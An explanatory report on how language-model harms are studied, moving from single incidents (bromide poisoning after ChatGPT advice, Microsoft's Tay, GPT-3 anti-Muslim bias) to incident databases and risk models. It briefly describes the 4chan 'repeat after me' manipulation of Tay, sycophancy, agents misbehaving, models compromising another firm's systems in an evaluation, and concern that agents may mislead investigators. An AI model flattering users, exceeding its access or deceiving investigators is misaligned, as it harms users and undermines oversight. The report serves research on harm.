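# From single incidents to system-level risk models in the study of language model harms

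## Harm, incident, hazard and risk: the terms

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Companies build chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT on these models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment that more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers. Some of those people come to harm, and researchers have studied how in two ways. Single-incident analysis reconstructs one event, or one striking output, to explain why it happened. A system-level risk model is an explicit account, in words, diagrams or numbers, of how the data, the model, the setting where it is used and feedback loops together produce harm. Both approaches use a few basic terms, which are easiest to learn from a real case.

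### A case of bromide poisoning

A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department and told staff that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating. He tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that the medical team found he had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which was common in the early 20th century and is now rare. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* explains that bromide can enter nerve cells through the channels that carry chloride, and that it disrupts normal brain activity once inside.

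A man read about the bad effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice he could find dealt with the sodium, so he set out to remove the chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and ate it in place of salt for three months. He then spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

Nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told the patient, because the physicians never had the conversation log. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. They think the text he read was probably about some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

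Single-incident analysis examines the possible causes of harm in a particular case. Here they include a chemically correct answer that was dangerous when applied to food, the lack of a warning, a question that may have left out its purpose, an online seller, and a man who had studied nutrition at college and trusted himself to run an experiment.

The other question is how often this kind of harm will happen, which details about one patient cannot answer. A rate needs a denominator, the total number of uses or users against which harmful cases are counted. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI figures cited in Daily Briefing's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage* (2026), or roughly 14.6 billion person-days of health questions a year. Dividing one poisoning by 14.6 billion means very little, because the poisoning is a case that physicians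 happened to recognise and publish, and it predates the usage figure. The better denominator may also be the number of people who asked how to replace salt, a far smaller group whose size cannot be determined from OpenAI's totals.

A test can measure how often a chatbot misjudges medical emergencies, but estimating how many people are injured also requires knowing how many users bring real emergencies to it and how many follow its advice. A study in *Nature Medicine* reported that ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot that OpenAI announced in January 2026, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, which means that it rated them as less urgent than they were. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the study had worked like an exam. The chatbot had to pick one of four lettered answers and could not ask questions, and the instructions limited what knowledge it could use. They ran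 five leading models through 17 scenarios, with 1,275 trials in the exam format and 850 with messages like those a patient would write, and found that the measured error depends partly on the format. Even a perfect format would give an error rate only for the emergencies in the test.

### The four terms

**Harm** is a realised injury or loss to a person, group or institution. The man's psychosis was a harm, but the bad answer by itself was not, since the physicians received a similar one and were not injured. A widely useful list of harms comes from *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which reviewed more than 30 existing frameworks, standards and laws for the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The list covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and legal obligations, and damage to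 property, communities or the environment. Psychological injury falls under health, and financial loss under property.

An **incident** is a recorded event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or nearly did. Because the event must be recorded, there would have been no incident to study if the hospital had treated the man without asking about his diet, even though the harm would have been the same. People also dispute whether a system contributed to a harm. In July 2026 a former pastor, Scott Winters, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The clot is a harm whoever is right, but evidence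 must settle whether the chatbot contributed to it.

Perset and Aranda, by contrast, use "incident" only for actual harm and classify near misses as hazards. Counting near misses as incidents is also reasonable, because investigators can learn as much about causes from an event that almost hurt someone as from one that did. Anyone comparing two tallies of AI incidents should check which definition each one uses.

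A **hazard** is a state of a system that could lead to harm under some conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in complex systems, give the example of a nuclear plant releasing radioactive material. Whether the release kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the closest city. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard. Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state worth preventing. An aircraft in flight could crash, but "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard because flying is what aircraft are for.

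The same reasoning applies to the chatbot. "People ask ChatGPT about their diet" fails the second test. "The chatbot names a toxic substance as a replacement for a food, without a warning" passes both, and it describes something OpenAI can change, unlike the online trade in sodium bromide. That behavior may have changed already. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (October 2026), the writer Sam Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the bromide advice. Illingworth was more worried about what their answers left out. The test was informal and shows only that this one form of the hazard did not appear on that occasion.

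**Risk** is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) takes this meaning from an international safety standard, ISO/IEC Guide 51. It also cites Kaplan and Garrick's 1981 formulation, which treats risk as a set of triplets, each stating what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Keeping the three separate is useful because an analyst who kept only the product of likelihood and severity might rate a thousand upset stomachs and one death as equal, and few people would want the same response to both.

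For Touzet and colleagues, a risk model has two parts. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm. Risk estimation then attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps, in numbers where the data allow and in ranked categories where they do not. They argue that estimates without scenarios give no full picture of the risk, and that scenarios without estimates cannot help anyone weigh one danger against another. A toy version for the bromide case fits on one line:

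expected poisonings per year = N × a × b × c

Here N is the number of people who ask a chatbot in a given year how to replace salt, a is the share of them whose answer names bromide without a warning, b is the share of that group who then eat bromide, and c is the share of those bromide eaters who fall ill. The case report gives none of these values. It does give good reason to believe that none of the shares is zero, but a single incident can add little more than that to the calculation.

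The toy model is still far from a system-level one because it treats *a* as a given number. A system-level model would also have to account for why the answer mentioned bromide and whether *a* changes as people use the product, which requires some knowledge of how the product is made.

### How a language model becomes a product

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a neural network, a large web of simple numerical units, over an enormous collection of text and have it predict what comes next. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. The network learns patterns this way, without anyone writing in a rule about salt. These patterns presumably include the fact that chloride and bromide are chemically related and that one can sometimes replace the other.

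**Post-training** is training that follows this first pass over large text collections and shapes how a model behaves, often using human ratings. In one common form, people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those marks, then adjust the first model towards replies that the second scores highly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Post-training is also an obvious stage at which to teach a chatbot to ask why someone would like to replace chloride.

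A model can also learn worse habits in post-training, because people tend to like agreement and their ratings can reward it. **Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. For example, if a man said he had found the flaw in all the dietary advice and planned to give up chloride, a sycophantic reply would praise his independent thinking and help him plan the diet. Nothing in the bromide case shows that this happened, but nobody can rule it out without the log.

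Next the company writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages and that the user does not normally see. It may also add filters that block some inputs or outputs. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses "AI system" for roughly this package: a pretrained model, usually with further training, plus any filters, ready to go into a product. The product then needs an interface. This can be a bare chat window or something like ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and connect data from wellness apps. The choice of interface affects safety because it changes what information the model has. A chatbot with access to a patient's records might have had some sign of the man's very restrictive diet, which a typed question about chloride would not have given it.

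The **deployment setting** is the product, users, purposes and institutions in which a model is used. The sentence about bromide would probably have hurt nobody if it had appeared on the help page of a firm that sells cleaning chemicals. Weidinger and colleagues base their framework on the point that context determines whether a capability causes harm, so they add people and society to the usual tests of what a model can do.

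### Components, systems and loops

A **component** is one part of a deployed system, such as the training data, the model, a filter or a user interface. Leveson and Thomas define a system as a set of components that act together towards some common goal, and the analyst has to decide where its boundary lies. The distinction matters because many harms do not begin with a broken part. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in coastal Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries sailed, the cars were moving with their engines off, so the devices disabled them. Nobody could drive them off at the other end, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The devices, cars and ferries had all worked, and each would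 have passed a separate inspection.

Something similar can happen between a chatbot and its user. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, using ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Three language models, working alone, named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to play the patient, randomly assigning them to use either one of the same models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was internet search or their own knowledge. People with a language model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the odds of success were 1.76 times higher in the group without one.

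The transcripts show that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of conversations with participants, depending on the model, often because people had left out symptoms. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. Participants also sometimes left the model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models made mistakes too. Two people described the signs of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. No one in the study was actually ill, and the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024, so the percentages should not be taken to describe current chatbots. The communication gap between models and users is the more durable finding. Testing the models alone could not have revealed it, and neither could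 the medical exam questions or simulated patients the researchers also tried.

Another weakness of testing a system's parts separately is that it assumes the parts do not affect one another. A **feedback loop** is a process in which a system's outputs change its later inputs. The shortest loop occurs within a conversation, where a reply shapes the user's next message, which shapes the next reply. Longer loops run through training. People rate a chatbot's answers, the company trains on the ratings, and the next version answers differently. The bromide case could have become part of such a loop. An answer from ChatGPT appears to have helped make a man ill, his illness led to a published report and much news coverage, and that text is now on the internet, where developers gather material for new models. This may be why the four chatbots did not repeat the advice in October 2026. Better post-training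 or a filter is an equally possible explanation, and an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell which is correct.

How do training data, a product, its users and the feedback loops between them together turn a language model's output into harm? How likely is that harm? What can researchers learn by modelling this whole path that they could not learn from a single incident, and what do they lose by modelling the path instead of studying the incident?

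## Studying incidents, singly and in databases

People investigating a single incident usually establish the timeline, try to reproduce the behaviour, name a cause and propose a repair. The physicians in the bromide case got only about halfway through these steps because they never had the conversation log. Microsoft's chatbot Tay illustrates the whole procedure better because it failed in public and many people tried to explain why, although their explanations still differ.

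### Tay, step by step

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. The bot imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman, and the company said it wanted to research "conversational understanding". At about 11:00 a thread about Tay opened on /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan, and users there spent the next several hours goading the bot. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post whatever text followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later, someone had posted instructions and a demonstration on 4chan. Tay was offline by the evening. By then it had posted messages denying the Holocaust and insulting a prominent female game developer, as Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune the next day.

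The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gathers 28 reports about Tay in an entry called *Incident 6*. Even for this short timeline, the entry is inconsistent, giving the date as 24 March in one field and 23 March in another.

The next step is to reproduce the behaviour. The 4chan demonstration was a replication of sorts, since anyone who typed the phrase could get the same result. This way of producing an offensive tweet is about as well established as anything in the case, but it does not explain all of the tweets. When asked about the comedian Ricky Gervais and atheism, Tay produced a garbled sentence about Hitler and totalitarianism that nobody had dictated to it. After Microsoft took the bot down, outsiders could not test where sentences like that came from. They had to rely on archived threads and on screenshots, which can leave out the preceding message and many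 of which the trolls had made.

Microsoft gave two accounts of the cause within days. In a Thursday statement that Ingram quotes, it attributed the trouble to the bot's learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Later that week Peter Lee, a Microsoft research executive, published an apology that blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability. Lee wrote that the company had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested the bot, but had overlooked this specific attack. He did not name the vulnerability, but a 2019 IEEE Spectrum article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, identifies it as a "repeat after me" function built into Tay that trolls exploited.

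If that function was the main cause, then Tay was largely an ordinary failure of software testing. A program can echo text on command without being able to learn, and Microsoft should have found and removed the function before launch. Tay might also have stored the dictated phrases and reused them later, but the surviving threads contain no clear example of this.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, attribute the Tay incident to learning. They use "learning software" for any program that changes itself in response to interactions, and they argue that its developers can never be confident about how it will behave. Developers should therefore expect unpleasant surprises and accept an extra burden of care when they release such software to the public. The three had made this argument since 2008, and they group Tay with a 2015 incident in which Google's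 photo software labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas.

This explanation fits the Gervais tweet better than the dictated ones. But their view of who was responsible holds up even if they are wrong about the mechanism. They point out that Microsoft could have had people watching Tay's output, at least for the first 24 hours, so that the public never saw the offensive tweets. That would have worked whether the cause was an attack, a leftover function or bad learning. The evidence about responsibility is stronger here than the evidence about cause, which is probably common when investigators can see a company's decisions but not its code. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* makes the related point that a post-mortem can clarify the programming choices and interactions that shaped Tay, but people still have limited ability to interpret what a machine has learned.

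The choice of cause matters most at the last step, when deciding on a repair. Someone who blames a coordinated attack will want more hostile testing before launch, someone who blames the function will delete it and improve quality checks, and someone who blames learning will put a person between the bot and the public. According to a Guardian report in the AI Incident Database entry, Tay came back briefly, tweeted about smoking drugs in front of the police, and went offline again. Microsoft made its successor, Zo, available only by invitation on one messaging app, and Wired called it a censored version of Tay. Restricting both what a bot can say and who can talk to it is a crude repair, but Microsoft could make it without knowing which explanation was right.

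### From an anecdote to a repeated test

A striking output can also prompt an experiment. In 2020, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received. Abubakar Abid, a researcher at Stanford, noticed how hard it was to get a continuation about Muslims that did not involve violence. One such output proves little, because the model's outputs are partly random and the next one might be harmless. Abid, Farooqi and Zou therefore ran the same prompt many times in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (2021).

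Researchers gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" and collected 100 continuations. They counted a continuation as violent if it contained words or phrases related to violence, and 66 of the 100 did. The rates for other religious groups were much lower. The violent continuations varied in their weapons and settings, which suggests that the model was not repeating a few memorised headlines. In a separate analogy test, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases and "Jewish" with "money" in 5%.

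They also tried to fix this by putting a short positive description of Muslims before the prompt. The six most effective adjectives reduced the rate of violent continuations from 66% to 20%, still above the rate for any other religious group in the study.

The study measured a hazard, as this report defines the term. It turned the anecdote into a rate, but only a rate across prompts. The 66% figure applies to one sentence opening in one version of one model, and nobody knows how many real users typed anything like it or what happened to them if they did.

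Later work showed how much the result of a test can depend on its wording. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022), Hemmatian and Varshney repeated the experiment on a newer GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and avoid toxic text. They found few violent continuations and only a very weak bias. When they replaced the names of the religions with common first names associated with them, violent continuations rose sharply and the bias against Muslims returned. A developer who had rerun only the original prompt might have concluded that the problem was solved. OpenAI retired the GPT-3 models in January 2024, so both sets of figures describe models that are no longer available, but the bias's return under a different prompt is a reason to distrust any fix that developers have tested only against the incident that led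 to it.

### What one case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm is possible. It can also show how the harm happened. With Tay, a typed phrase became a public tweet within seconds. A case can also show who was in a position to prevent the harm, which courts usually need to know. Lee accepted full responsibility on Microsoft's behalf for not foreseeing the possibility.

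A single case cannot show how often a harm occurs, for the reasons discussed with the bromide poisoning. It is also weak evidence for a general cause. Tay's learning, its audience, its persona and its "repeat after me" function could all have contributed, and one event gives no way to vary one factor while holding the others constant. Harms that build up slowly are difficult to study for a different reason, which is that there may be no event to reconstruct. For instance, when a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions over several weeks, the case tends to become visible only when the person is in crisis.

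In 2026 detailed case reports became common again, and this time developers wrote many of them. Most covered agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. OpenAI had already explained publicly why, in 2025, it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but a running series of cases is new.

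A developer is much better placed to study an incident than the bromide physicians were, because it normally has the logs, can run the same model on the same task again, and can test a repair before releasing it. But the developer also chooses what to publish, so someone outside OpenAI who reads 19 cases cannot tell whether there were 20 in all or 2,000.

Even developers may not know about some incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recall that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's researchers ran a security evaluation with safeguards too weak to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. The number of known cases rose because people had started looking, so a rising count in a database may reflect more searching rather than more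 incidents.

### Who puts an incident in a database

A database collects many such cases so that researchers can look for patterns across them. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit reports, mostly news articles, which human editors then group by event. It defines incidents to include alleged harms and near misses as well as proven injuries. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents there, drawn from 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, or about 40 each. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching systematically, so the contents depend heavily on what a hundred or so people happen to read.

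The newest entries in September 2026 on the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page show how varied its incidents are. An AI transcription tool had added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record. Police in Florida had arrested a man over sexual deepfakes of women. Two American police officers had used licence-plate readers to track women they knew, which did not involve language models. The news report on one of those officers dates from 2022. Another new entry concerned a knife attack in Zürich in October 2024, which the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT. Counting incidents by date of entry would therefore place events from 2022 and 2024 in 2026.

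The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost fully automated. A news platform supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up article that appears a week later can enter as a new event. The monitor also picks up stories about general trends that don't describe a specific incident.

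The way incidents are counted can greatly change the total. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations where US users had sought support. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025 in the OECD monitor, but removing duplicates and general stories left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database they found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using their program, they estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries that summarised a widespread problem, one of them based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

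They then tried to estimate the true numbers from figures that OpenAI had published about its own users. By their estimate, conversations with a harmful response rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations in which US users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about a third. The estimate is rough because it assumes that other companies' chatbots and their users behave like ChatGPT and its users, but it shows how a database could record more incidents each year even as each conversation becomes less likely to include a harmful response.

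The third well-known resource, the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports and rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. *Harm Taxonomy* reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample, and that a scale for single incidents cannot capture harm that spreads across many events, such as job losses. The "negligible" level includes incidents with no reported harm of the given type, so a high count at that level may not be evidence of any such harm.

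The classification adds a layer of judgement to the reporting. In the Tay entry, a machine classification that uses another MIT scheme gives the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional", but Microsoft had described a deliberate attack by people. A researcher who searched those fields for intentional attacks would not find Tay, although Microsoft's account is among the 28 reports attached to the entry. An older set of labels covers three types of failure (a faulty specification, a lack of robustness, and inadequate monitoring or control), and Tay has all three labels.

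### A study of 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), is probably the most careful attempt so far to learn from such records. They combined the AI Incident Database with a similar repository, AIAAIC, and kept the 499 incidents in which a system that generates text, images, audio or video was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because it is curated automatically. Two of the researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents, then coded the rest independently and met to settle disagreements. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people harmed, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed.

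Most incidents harmed someone who had not used the system, typically the subject of a deepfake or a company defrauded with a faked voice. Failures in how people used the technology appeared in 301 incidents, 198 of which involved malicious use. On accountability, Li and colleagues conclude that the people who choose to use generative AI get its benefits, while most of the recorded harm falls on people who made no such choice.

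The finding needs some care when applied to language models, because only 219 of the 499 incidents involved systems that output text. These systems often stated falsehoods as fact, whereas malicious use was the most common failure for every other type of output. When a chatbot misinforms its user, the user is the one at risk, as in the bromide case. An earlier study of 639 AI incidents of all kinds, by Velázquez and colleagues in 2024, found that the great majority harmed the person dealing directly with the system. The two results may differ because generative AI harms different people than AI in general does, or because Velázquez and colleagues used a language model to classify the incidents.

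Some of the coding rules, though workable, also affect the totals. The coders kept only the two most severe harms from any incident that involved more than two. When a report did not establish whether anyone had been hurt, they assumed the worst plausible outcome, so some of the 499 "harms" are suppositions. For example, one user had a dog put down on a chatbot's advice, and the coders treated the decision as a mistake that had seriously harmed the user.

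Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably does not represent the real range or frequency of harms. Sensational and easily understood subjects such as deepfakes may be over-reported. Secret use of AI at school or work may go unreported, as may problems inside companies, which have little reason to publicise them. Li and colleagues also say they generally cannot infer from incident reports that a failure caused a harm. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that use-related issues "caused" most of the incidents, but changed this in the published version to the more cautious claim that the incidents are "associated with" use-related failures.

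### Developers' lists against the record

Model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models, offer some evidence of whether developers anticipated the kinds of harm recorded in incident databases. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues examined 461,181 model cards from the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained nothing useful, including nearly 53,000 that were the site's blank template.

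A language model extracted 37,401 mentions of risk from the remaining cards. The researchers sorted these into seven categories and compared them with 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about technical limits and failures (37%). Those two categories made up 27% and 24% of recorded incidents, so developers were worrying about real problems. The gaps in what they covered are in the other five categories.

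| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook fraud, manipulation and misinformation, possibly because these depend on unpredictable human behaviour. The gap between 4% and 22% for malicious use is large enough to take seriously, and it is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings.

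There are two reasons not to read the table as a scorecard, however. It counts every mention, including copies, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates of others, so a paragraph pasted from a popular model into thousands of derivatives counts thousands of times. More importantly, the right-hand column shows only the harms that reached a database. Social and economic harm makes up 18% of researchers' concerns but 4% of incidents. The researchers may be exaggerating it, or it may seldom make the news as an event. Rao and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and call the researchers' attention forward-looking. They do not apply the same doubt to fraud, which may well be over-represented because deepfake scams make good news stories.

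### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass before it appears in a public database. If it fails any one of them, the harm will be missing from the database. In the bromide poisoning, a laboratory had to find bromide in the man's blood (detection), and somebody had to connect it with a chatbot (attribution). The hospital had to make and keep a record (recording), and the physicians had to publish the case (disclosure). A contributor or a news-scanning program then had to pick up the report (capture), and the case had to meet the database's definition of an incident (scope).

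Suppose that each filter lets through a certain share of the cases that reach it, and call the shares p₁ to p₆. Then:

actual events = recorded events ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆)

If each of the six shares is one half, their product is 1/64, and 300 records imply 300 × 64 = 19,200 events. If each share is 30%, the product is 0.000729, and 300 records imply about 411,500 events. Either 50% or 30% would be a defensible guess for the share of chatbot injuries a hospital would notice, yet the totals differ by a factor of more than 20. Mengesha and colleagues give no values for the shares, so both totals are illustrations, not estimates.

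Some harms are more likely than others to pass the filters. Mengesha and colleagues think that a shocking chatbot output in the United States, which spreads online until the company has to respond, is very likely to enter the database, while a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language is very unlikely to. If the first kind of event passes each filter 80% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the database will contain about 360 of the first for every one of the second, even if the two are equally common. A pie chart of recorded harms could therefore be this lopsided without showing which problem is bigger.

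Comparisons over time have a similar problem. If journalists, doctors and the public become more alert to AI, so that each of the six shares rises from 50% to 60%, the 300 records become almost 900 with no change in the number of events. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparing two periods is safer than trusting either total, because a stable bias cancels out. They are right about a stable bias, but public attention to AI has not been stable in recent years.

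Mengesha and colleagues also treat the record as a lower limit on the true amount of harm, since at least the recorded cases happened. This is reasonable for cleaned data, but duplicates, near misses and unproven allegations can inflate a raw count, as the drop from 77 entries to three cases shows.

### Proposals for better reporting

One way to learn the shares would be to make reporting compulsory, as it largely is in aviation and nuclear power. Existing AI reporting laws are narrow. The EU's AI Act obliges companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the reports go to different authorities and nobody has to combine or publish them. California's law on frontier models, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027, apply only to a handful of developers and to catastrophes, security breaches and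 losses of control, so they would not cover a man who poisons himself with sodium bromide. Neither law requires public disclosure.

Matias and Zhang wrote their October 2026 proposals in response to the RAISE Act. They object that the law selects models by the money and computing power used to train them, although an agent's danger depends more on how independently it acts, which tools it has and where people use it. They also want incident reports from every company involved in deploying a model, because the original developer may not see the incidents. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can download and run the model privately, and no incident will show up in the developer's logs.

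Matias and Zhang's other proposals concern the quality of incident reports. There are no agreed standards for describing an AI incident or analysing one afterwards, and they expect transparency rules to produce unreliable information until there are. They think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, so they propose cheaper and easier ways to report, along with strict rules on conflicts of interest. They also worry that training can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, so an agent may not give investigators a true account of why it did something.

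These measures would weaken some filters more than others. Reports from deployers should improve detection, and easier reporting should improve disclosure. It is less clear that any of them would help when a doctor never thinks to ask about a chatbot. Confidential reporting might bring in cases that firms will not publish, and Li and colleagues mention such a repository under development at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. Even complete reporting would give only the number of incidents, and calculating a rate would also require a count of uses.

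Even an unrepresentative record can reveal a kind of harm that nobody had listed. While coding their 499 incidents, Li and colleagues repeatedly found a problem that was missing from the published lists of AI harms. Several magazines had closed their online submission pages because they received more poor machine-written stories than their editors could handle. Job application portals are vulnerable to the same problem. Earlier work had discussed how automation might affect human creativity over decades, but it had missed the immediate burden on the people who must sort human work from the rest. Li and colleagues named this harm "overburdening ecosystems" and found it in 26 incidents. Because the databases are biased, that count can't be used to estimate how common the harm is, but the incidents still show that it occurs. The trend method of Mengesha and colleagues could not have found it,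 because an analyst using that method has to specify a harm before counting it. They acknowledge that their approach will not identify new ways for harm to arise.

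## Why researchers widened the unit of study, and how far practice followed

Researchers first argued for studying more than a model's outputs before ChatGPT, in work on other machine-learning systems. In the late 2010s, many computer scientists were trying to make these systems fair. They usually treated the system as a black box, defined fairness as a mathematical relation between its inputs and outputs, and adjusted the model until the relation held. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) called this a category error in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They argued that fairness is a property of a court or a hiring process, and that the model is only one part of either.

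Their main example is a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear for a hearing. A developer can guarantee that the score's recommendations differ between racial groups by no more than a set amount. But judges make the final decision, and they may follow the score, ignore it, or depart from it more often for some defendants than for others. For example, a tool might recommend release for 60 of 100 white defendants and 60 of 100 Black defendants. If the judge accepts all of the release recommendations for white defendants but overrules a quarter of those for Black defendants, 60 white and 45 Black defendants go home, so the court's decisions break the guarantee even though the tool's recommendations meet it.

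Selbst and colleagues call this the framing trap, the failure to consider the whole system in which fairness matters. They describe four others. The portability trap is reusing a tool in a setting it was not built for, and the formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of a contested idea. The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes the people around it, as when a judge starts deferring to a number because it looks rigorous. The solutionism trap is never asking whether to build the tool at all.

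Selbst and colleagues proposed drawing the system's boundary around at least one technical and one social element, such as a risk score and the judge who uses it. They accepted that some things must be left out, because a model of the whole network of people and things would lose the benefits of abstraction. They also warned that when too little is known about a setting, approximating it is as likely to make things worse as better. That warning applies to any system-level risk model, and so does the portability trap. Companies sell language models for almost every purpose, so an analyst who has modelled a chatbot's use by patients must do much of the work again for lawyers. Because the argument rests on examples and social theory, it shows that a narrow analysis can miss unfairness, but not how often this happens.

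In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) made a similar complaint about research on bias in software that processes human language. They read 146 papers and recorded each one's reasons for studying bias and what it measured. Thirty papers gave unfair allocation as a reason, meaning that a system might deny people jobs or credit because of their social group. Only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it, while 58 did so for stereotyping. About one paper in six named a harm such as stereotyping alongside a more distant one, usually the unfair screening of job applicants, and many of these used the distant harm to justify the work without measuring it.

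Researchers used the word "bias" for different problems. Some papers on racial bias dealt with text about Black people, while others dealt with software that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviours are harmful, in what way, to whom and why, and to learn from the people affected. They regard demeaning a group, or failing to recognise that it exists, as a harm in its own right. A study of outputs can therefore be a study of harm if the researchers say who is harmed, even if they don't trace a stereotype to a consequence such as a lost job.

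Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues traced several harms to training data in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots". Later that year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues tried to map the risks of the technology as a whole in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. The 23 authors, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, finished the work more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They described 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxic language, leaks of sensitive information, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human-like conversation, and effects on jobs, access and the environment. They marked each risk as observed or anticipated. One of the risks was material harm from poor medical information, which the bromide patient appears to have suffered.

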